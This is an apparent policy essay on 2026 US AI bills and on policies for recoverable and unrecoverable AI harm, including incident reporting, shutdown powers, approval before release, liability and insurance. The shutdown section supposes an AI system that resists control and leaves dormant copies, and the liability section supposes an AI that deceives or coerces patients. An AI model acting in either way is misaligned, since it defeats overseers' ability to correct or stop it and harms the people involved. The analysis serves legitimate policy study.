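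These limits might take effect too late. Most of the act would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the limits would not apply until July 2028. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the act became law, but only once the government had recognised a danger. The Kill Switch Act has a much shorter deadline for rules, 90 days, but it requires the government to do much less.

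Anthropic has proposed a narrower bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Other federal agencies could not suspend the model, and the law would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

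A judge would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but a hearing takes time. If the government learned of an attack as late as OpenAI did in July, it might have very little time left to prove its case.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, went further in an outline published on 30 November. He proposed mandatory risk assessments before training, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar thought this was too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently. Under their proposal, companies would have to suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, and executives who broke the law could spend decades in prison, according to TechRadar's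 *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

Company practice seems to have influenced some of these proposals. Amodei's essay of 12 September suggested putting independent evaluators inside AI companies. The next day, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising ideas. METR's researchers began working inside Anthropic in October, and by December the SAFE AI Act would have required government evaluators there. This fits Karnofsky's view that governments can more easily require what a developer already does. The act's limits on pace will be a harder test of his view, because they go beyond anything developers do routinely.

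### The case against new federal rules

President Trump opposes binding AI regulation and any deliberate slowing of frontier development. Many in Congress who are more open to regulation share one of the main worries behind his position, that China would overtake the United States. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," the Iowa Republican Joni Ernst said at the September hearing. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place".

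Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China would let AI agents run out of control. Its government already severely restricts the internet and social media, and he thought it would be just as strict with agents that threatened its control of the economy. His argument is reasonable for agents the public can use, but less convincing for military or secret research, where a government might accept more risk to gain an advantage.

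The argument that regulation would help China catch up is much stronger against some rules than others. American developers could lose their lead during a long pause, but an incident report or an outside audit need not delay a model by much. Better protection for model weights might even help them stay ahead. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that China is already stealing weights from American companies. If so, neither slowing down nor speeding up would be a good way to stay ahead without better security.

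Amodei accepts part of the objection. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, but he wants developers to go slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

Another reason for caution is that the recent incidents did relatively little damage. According to Baker Botts, leading developers' disclosures suggest that none caused a billion dollars in damage or widespread deaths. A legislator might reasonably prefer voluntary reviews until the evidence is clearer, since a bad statute is hard to repeal. This is a good argument if the worst outcome is another repairable breach, but it is much weaker if the next failure could do permanent damage.

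Some supporters of AI safety have also opposed federal bills, because a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed. He still thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it displaced so many state laws. Companies, by contrast, would rather follow one set of rules than 50.

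A bill that overcame these objections would still have to get past a Senate filibuster and the president. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so a bill that every Democrat supported would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The same bill would then need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a strong AI law could probably get past a filibuster but not a veto, unless its supporters weakened it considerably or public concern grew.

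According to Wiblin, four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. This support has not yet changed the administration's position. Less ambitious measures, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress, might win enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### What was under way before July

A disaster may have little influence on a bill introduced after it. The table lists the earliest known version of each main federal measure and how far it had progressed.

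| Measure | Earliest known version | Stage on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reviews of new models | Executive order, early June | In force, but voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Discussion draft, 4 June | In a House committee; revised in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Draft text, 13 July | In a House committee |
| White House accord | Late September | Signed, but voluntary |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, 19 November | Discussion draft |
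| MONITOR Act | Early December | Senate bill |
| Deadline for hiring auditors | Early December | Due on 31 December |

Older proposals in Congress included a 2025 Senate bill that would have created a federal programme to test advanced AI, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The White House had also changed its mind before the breach. Bullock traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Officials had spent months dismissing the danger that AI might pose to national security, but the model's abilities led them to take it seriously before it had caused a disaster.

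Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte turned their June draft into the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks, which the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject. By then, the public had known of OpenAI's role in the breach for only two days, so the breach may have drawn attention to the bill but can hardly have caused it.

Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have a federal office track how far AI systems can develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the bill as a direct response to a statement that more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed in July. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

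The breach seems to have had more influence on how people argued for regulation. On 16 September, consumer groups, family campaigners and AI safety organisations sent the Senate a joint letter, published by ARI (2026). They wrote that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts warranted a strong response, and that advanced AI posed "plausibly existential risks to humanity". The groups used recoverable incidents as evidence of an unrecoverable danger, and hoped to secure binding standards and mandatory independent audits. Beyer also cited recent incidents when he presented the SAFE AI Act.

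The biggest change in the bills concerned state laws, and its timing suggests that the election mattered at least as much as the breach. The June draft would have blocked state rules on how companies develop AI for three years. In July, the FRONTIER Act would have blocked only new state requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in mid-September, two months after the breach, would still have overridden state laws. Trahan agreed to leave stronger state laws in place only on 19 November, after the Democrats' victory. But different people wrote the Senate draft, and state politicians and campaigners had been objecting for months, so neither the breach nor the election explains the whole change.

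Congress was also slow to move the bills it already had. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that in mid-September none of the bills from the June draft had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December, but by the end of November he had not signed on to Trahan's revised version. By contrast, Kefauver's stalled drug bill became law three months after the newspaper story about Kelsey and thalidomide. However, the public could see what thalidomide had done to children, while most participants in the August focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face breach.

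The next federal law on AI may be a set of limits on chip exports that has nothing to do with the summer's incidents. In late October, the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Within weeks, leaders of both parties in the House supported adding these limits to the annual defence bill. It helped that lawmakers had already written several versions of them, that the bill was due by the end of the year, and that members who disagreed about AI safety could agree about China.

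## Policies designed for recoverable and unrecoverable harm

The bills before Congress combine several kinds of policy, such as incident reporting, shutdown orders and approval before release. Any of these can help with recoverable harm even if it is adopted after an accident, because it will be in force for the next one. A policy can prevent unrecoverable harm only if it takes effect before the damage becomes permanent.

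| Policy | When it acts | What must exist beforehand | Use against unrecoverable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and investigations | After a failure or near miss | Monitoring and clear definitions | Only if a smaller failure comes first |
| Pre-set triggers | When a stated event occurs | An observable event and an agreed response | Good if the event comes well before the harm |
| Off-the-shelf measures | During a crisis | An agreed draft and people able to enforce it | Only if the crisis leaves time to act |
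| Emergency shutdown | During an incident | Physical control of computers, networks and power | Only while people can still regain control |
| Resilience | Before and during an incident | Backups and secure infrastructure | Can keep some disasters recoverable |
| Approval before training or release | Before the risky step | Reliable tests and a capable regulator | Strong if the tests work |
| Liability and insurance | Payment afterwards, incentive beforehand | Courts, and developers able to pay | Only by making developers expect a cost |

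### Reporting and investigation

Incident reports let a regulator learn of a failure at one company and warn the others. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the deadlines for these reports. The EU allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU rule is unusual in treating irreversible harm as more urgent, but it applies only after the disruption has happened.

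A deadline is useful only if somebody notices the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also find that AI, unlike older high-risk industries, has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier model to the public. This is a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is not an unacceptable threat. It might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit software flaws. Any later event that weakened one of these claims would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt.

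The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate containment and investigate the cause. It could also require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness, so that the whole industry would learn from one company's failure.

The definition does not cover dangers that nobody thought of, because the case will contain no claim about them for an incident to weaken. Ortega also designed the regime for publicly released models, so it would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face, though he notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too.

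### Triggers that do not wait for harm

A trigger is an event, stated in advance, that obliges someone to respond. Most existing triggers for reporting AI incidents require confirmed harm, as the state laws do for stolen weights. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that some events should trigger a response at once. They list help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. They cite as precedent the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

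Policies designed for unrecoverable harm would take effect before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and no single party can see both the warning and its consequences. The theft of a model's weights meets all three conditions. It meets the third because the developer can see that the weights were stolen but not what the thieves are doing with them.

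Gomez and colleagues also assess irreversibility separately from severity, at least for harm that crosses borders. They ask whether people can contain the incident, regain control of the system, repair the technical damage and restore society to its earlier state. An official using these questions could treat a severe but repairable breach differently from a permanent loss.

Triggers can also miss harm that builds up gradually. At one point, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, but no single image would have counted as a severe incident. EU rules address a similar problem by requiring banks and other financial firms to add together computer failures that have the same cause.

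Setting a trigger for continuous harm is even harder, because it would either stay on permanently or never go off. Banks monitor fraud by looking for abnormal changes in the rate of losses, and Gomez and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI's psychological effects. A similar method might provide a trigger for gradual disempowerment, but people would first have to agree on what to measure.

They tested their own criteria on ten hand-picked incidents and found gaps. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin did not meet the criteria for an international response, even though the criteria include a test for near misses. Ten incidents chosen this way can show where the criteria fail but not how often they fail.

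### Measures drafted before a crisis

An off-the-shelf measure saves the time it takes to write a law or treaty. Chatham House cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. A draft had existed for years before governments were ready to adopt it. The amendment is better evidence for drafts saving time than for drafts working in an emergency, because no disaster prompted it.

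Chatham House says governments need to settle a measure's scope, main obligations and method of enforcement before a crisis. They should also write the measure in separate parts, so that they can adopt the ones that fit the crisis, and have agencies ready to enforce it. Existing bodies could prepare too. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its crisis procedures to cover financial shocks caused by AI.

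Governments might still disagree about what had happened. Chatham House therefore recommends preparing joint investigations, emergency contacts between governments, and technical teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes. It also recommends practising with simulated crises. These steps would help most after an incident with a disputed cause, such as an AI-assisted pandemic.

Policies drafted before a crisis can go out of date or address a different crisis from the one that occurs. The Kill Switch Act was ready when the Hugging Face breach became public, but it might not have covered the breach. Drafting policies in separate parts and revising them regularly would make such mismatches less likely. However, even a perfect draft can't help if the damage becomes permanent before anyone can adopt it.

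### Shutting systems down and surviving the shutdown

Governments can act faster with emergency powers than by passing new laws because the authority already exists. Chatham House recommends powers that take effect automatically under stated conditions and let governments demand data or temporarily restrict AI systems. It also wants courts to set limits and governments to disclose how they use the powers, since a government could misuse them.

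The power to order a shutdown is useful only if somebody can carry it out. Gruetzemacher recommends different tools for different incidents. If AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, an automatic circuit breaker can pause them, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. If a system is resisting, people may have to escalate from isolating it to shutting down networks and datacentres, and finally power stations.

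People would then have to remove the system before restoring service, because it might have left dormant copies elsewhere. A shutdown order against one developer would not reach those copies, or copies of a model whose weights were already public.

Large shutdowns could kill people who depend on powered medical equipment or on deliveries of food and medicine, so a false alarm could do serious harm. Suppose a shutdown costs $50 billion and has a 50% chance of stopping a real emergency. If the emergency would cause $200 billion of repairable damage, officials should order the shutdown only if they think the alarm is at least 50% likely to be real. If the emergency would cause a permanent loss worth $10 trillion, that threshold falls to 1%.

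Backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity would make the same decision easier. If they cut the cost of a shutdown to $10 billion, the thresholds would fall to 10% and 0.2%. Gruetzemacher argues, without giving figures, that officials are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know the country can cope with it. He also expects such preparations to deter a hostile AI system, because it would be less sure of winning, but nobody has tested this.

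Resilience also has an economic justification. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, 2026), Jackson expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, and therefore argues that countries should compete on AI's benefits minus the losses from accidents. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from advanced AI and loses 30 to accidents, while another starts two years later and gains the same amount but loses only 10. The second country's total net gain would match the first's nine years after the first country started, and exceed it from then on.

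This argument could appeal to politicians who do not believe in extinction risk, but it mostly concerns recoverable accidents. Restoring a company's database quickly does nothing to stop an AI takeover. Gruetzemacher's proposed physical controls over robots and power stations are more relevant to that danger.

### Approval before training or release

If a model needs a regulator's approval before release, the regulator can stop a dangerous one before anyone outside the company has it. This is especially valuable if the developer plans to publish the weights. The developer would have to support its case for release with evidence, perhaps in a document like the one Ortega proposes, and the regulator would need staff who could check that evidence.

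Approval before training would come even earlier, so it could prevent harm during training or internal use, when the incidents of 2026 occurred. But the regulator would have no finished model to test, so it would have to judge from the developer's plans and safeguards, the size of the training run and the behaviour of earlier models.

A safety test can block safe models and approve dangerous ones. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly fails 5% of safe models. A regulator relying on the test would block nine dangerous models and about 50 safe ones, and would approve one dangerous model. Blocking that many safe models might be excessive if the harm were small and repairable, but reasonable if approving one dangerous model could cause permanent harm. The calculation also assumes that the regulator knows the test's error rates, and Anthropic's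 trouble interpreting its biological tests suggests that regulators often will not.

### Charging for a catastrophe through a smaller accident

Approval requires a regulator to know which precautions are good enough. Liability leaves that question to developers, who usually know more, and makes them pay damages if they get it wrong. But nobody can sue after human extinction, and a developer that caused a million deaths would go bankrupt long before compensating the victims' families.

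In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using tort law, which lets people sue for harm that does not involve a broken contract. When a smaller accident could have become a catastrophe, he would have courts add punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's loss, to account for that risk.

Suppose releasing a model creates a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage, which the developer can pay for. The release also creates a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion. The expected costs are

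0.01 × $100 million = $1 million

0.000001 × $100 trillion = $100 million.

The accident has a 1% chance of happening and would cause $100 million in harm, so under ordinary damages the developer would expect to pay $1 million. That is about 1% of the $101 million total expected cost of the accident and the catastrophe. The catastrophe will never reach a court, so damages for the accident must cover the expected cost of both. They must be $101 million / 0.01 = $10.1 billion, of which $100 million compensates the victims and $10 billion is punitive.

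Like Paul Ohm, Weil also favours strict liability, because carelessness would be hard to prove when nobody knows how to build a safe system. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives a formula for each victim's share of the punitive damages:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm that no court could compensate, here $100 million. C_P is the victim's actual loss, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected in advance. E_P measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and E_A is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries. The measure is 1 if halving the risk of the injury also halves the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by only 10%.

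With one kind of accident and one victim, S is $100 million × ($100 million / $1 million) × 1 = $10 billion, as before. C_T must be the harm expected in advance. Weil's post also suggests that courts could estimate it from the harm a system has actually done. In this example, that would cut the punitive damages to $100 million, and a developer would expect to pay only $1 million for a risk worth $100 million.

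#### Bankruptcy

A developer with only $2 billion cannot pay $10.1 billion, so it would expect to lose 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, which is about a fifth of the harm it expects to cause. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion bill but that many start-ups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI. OpenAI has become far more valuable since then, so it would now find $10.1 billion easier to raise.

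But $100 trillion is a low estimate of the cost of extinction, since it is only about a year of global economic output. If each of the world's eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, the figure US agencies use, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion. The damages for the accident would then be about $8 trillion, more than any AI company could pay.

#### Guesswork about the tail

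Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million risk of something that has never happened. The right damages would be $1.1 billion if the real risk were one in ten million, and about $100 billion if it were one in 100,000. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause particular catastrophes and how likely it would be to do so. Juries would then hear from experts and estimate the risk that a reasonable developer should have seen before release.

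In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says that juries need not be precise, because developers would still have roughly the right incentive if juries' errors were not biased in one direction. Trout is less optimistic in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) and thinks a developer might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

American courts might also refuse to award so much. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in this example is 100 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that his proposal would require changes to the law.

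#### Whether the two risks share a cause

The plan works best if whatever prevents the accident also prevents the catastrophe. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives or coerces patients into taking part. If the developer taught the system not to deceive people, that might also make it less likely to seize power. Fixing an ordinary billing error would be much less likely to reduce that risk.

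Weil's formula charges more for accidents closely related to the catastrophe, but only relative to other accidents. If there is just one kind of accident, E_P equals E_A, and the developer owes the full $10 billion even if that accident is only weakly related to the catastrophe.

A developer might also prevent the accident without making the catastrophe less likely. Suppose the developer cuts the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.1%. If damages stayed at $10.1 billion, its expected bill would fall by 90% even though the risk of catastrophe was unchanged. The formula corrects for this by raising the damages to about $100 billion, but damages that large are more likely to bankrupt the developer. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that developers might have a strong incentive to eliminate warning shots without reducing catastrophic risk much.

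The proposal does not need an actual accident, since the prospect of one could be enough to make a developer careful. But if a type of catastrophe would come without any smaller accident, no lawsuit could make the developer pay for the risk beforehand. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts this and adds that liability has little influence on governments and may drive developers abroad. He still thinks liability should be the centrepiece of AI policy. That is hard to accept for the catastrophes that matter most, because liability depends on smaller accidents happening first.

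### Insurance and the nuclear model

A law could require developers to insure themselves, so that victims get paid even if a developer goes bankrupt. An insurer also has reason to inspect its customers, charge riskier ones more and refuse the worst. This could restrain a developer whose managers do not believe in the danger, because they would have to convince an insurer that stood to lose money.

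The Price-Anderson Act, which made American nuclear utilities share the cost of one another's accidents, is the usual model. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that each nuclear site has $500 million of ordinary insurance. If damages exceeded that amount, the owners of 95 reactors would contribute up to $158 million per reactor, bringing the total to about $15.5 billion. If that ran out, Congress would decide whether to provide more relief, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

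Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a similar system for AI. Only the developer would be liable, whether or not it had been careless, and its liability would be capped. A company can never pay more than it has, so compulsory insurance with a cap well above the company's own resources gives victims more than they would otherwise get, even though a cap seems to favour the developer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that this insurance does nothing to limit the damage itself.

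There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so five developers would each have to promise about $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's shared fund. Experts at an October panel in Washington noted that the developers' models may also have the same weaknesses (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). Suppose an insurer covers ten developers, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss. The chance of two or more claims in the same year would be only about 0.4%. If a single flaw made all ten fail together, the expected loss would still be $1 billion a year, but the insurer would face a 1% chance of a $100 billion bill.

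Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly predicts that private insurers will manage losses in the low tens of billions but not the collapse of critical infrastructure. Insurers are also wary of much smaller risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies.

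People disagree about whether insurers would make developers safer. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Tech Policy Press) credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws a much more sceptical lesson from cyber insurance.

Trout recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through a specialised insurer they jointly own. Each developer would then have a reason to monitor the others, as nuclear utilities do. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund his research.

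The government could charge developers for risks that nobody can insure. Trout (2024) proposes a fee for each large training run, which would be $100 million in the earlier example. Developers would pay it even if no smaller accident ever happened, so the fee avoids the main weakness of Weil's plan. For extinction risk, the fee would in effect be a tax, because nobody would be left to claim compensation.

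The fee still depends on guesswork. Trout would survey experts and developers and reward answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, this encourages people to answer honestly if they expect most others to do so, but developers could save a lot of money by agreeing to understate the danger. The fee also does not stop a developer that is willing to pay it. For less extreme disasters, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation could make the public cover the losses while companies keep the profits.

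### What an 18-month delay could mean

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would double 4.5 times in that period. The rules would therefore first apply to systems that could do tasks about 23 times (2^4.5) as long as those the legislators had in mind.

The trend comes mainly from METR, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, gave a doubling time of roughly four months. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for the length at which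 models succeed 80% of the time.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 6.2 | About 70 times |
| 4 months | 4.5 | About 23 times |
| 7 months | 2.6 | About 6 times |

These figures are rough. METR said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the best models had already reached that level. A 23-fold increase from 16 hours would be about nine working weeks, far beyond what METR could measure. The tasks are also mostly in software. Progress could slow down or speed up.

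A model that can complete tasks 23 times as long is not necessarily 23 times as dangerous, and it might still lack some ability it would need to cause a catastrophe. The calculation is better evidence that rules will be out of date than that a disaster will happen before they apply.

Delaying a rule does much more damage when the harm cannot be undone. If early accidents are recoverable, a late rule can still prevent later ones. But if a licensing rule takes 18 months to start and a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model in that time, the rule cannot recall them.

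### Rules that come too early or too late

A rule written early may be badly designed because the people writing it know too little. Suppose AI poses a 5% risk of catastrophe over five years, and a well-designed rule would halve whatever risk remains when it takes effect. A rule written now has a 50% chance of being well designed, while one that takes effect in 18 months has a 90% chance. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each rule would be expected to remove.

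| Approach | Risk spread evenly over five years | 3 of the 5 points in the first 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Early rule, never revised | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Late rule | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| Early rule, revised after 18 months | 1.95 | 1.65 |

Waiting is better than a fixed early rule if the risk is spread evenly, but worse if most of it comes soon. An early rule that the government later improves is best in both cases, though the calculation ignores what the rules cost and assumes that the government does make the improvement. If there is a 50% chance that it never does, the early rule would remove 1.60 points when the risk is spread evenly, barely more than the late rule.

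A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, is one way to force a revision. Trout recommends one for his fee. But legislators can renew a bad law without much thought. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 as a ten-year measure and has kept extending it. Legislators could also let a good law lapse because they are deadlocked or because several quiet years have made it seem unnecessary.

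Whether a rule should expire by default depends on what would happen if it lapsed by mistake. If a reporting duty expires, Congress can restore it, though some information will have been lost. If a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models expires, developers could publish them within days, and no later law could reverse that. It would make sense to let reporting duties expire automatically but to keep restrictions on irreversible steps until a regulator finds that they are no longer needed.

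A regulator can also start early without imposing the strictest rules at once by gaining its powers in stages. It might first collect reports, then require audits, and finally gain the power to block a model once AI reached a stated capability. Ortega designed his regime to be light until models became dangerous. Weil now proposes insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

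The stages have to depend on something people can observe before the harm occurs. A power that begins only after 50 deaths would come too late if the harm came from stolen weights, and one that depends on an ambiguous test might never begin. The regulator also needs staff, tests and a working way to shut systems down before its powers begin. If it started hiring only when AI reached the stated capability and took a year to get ready, it would face systems that could do tasks eight times as long, assuming task length doubles every four months.
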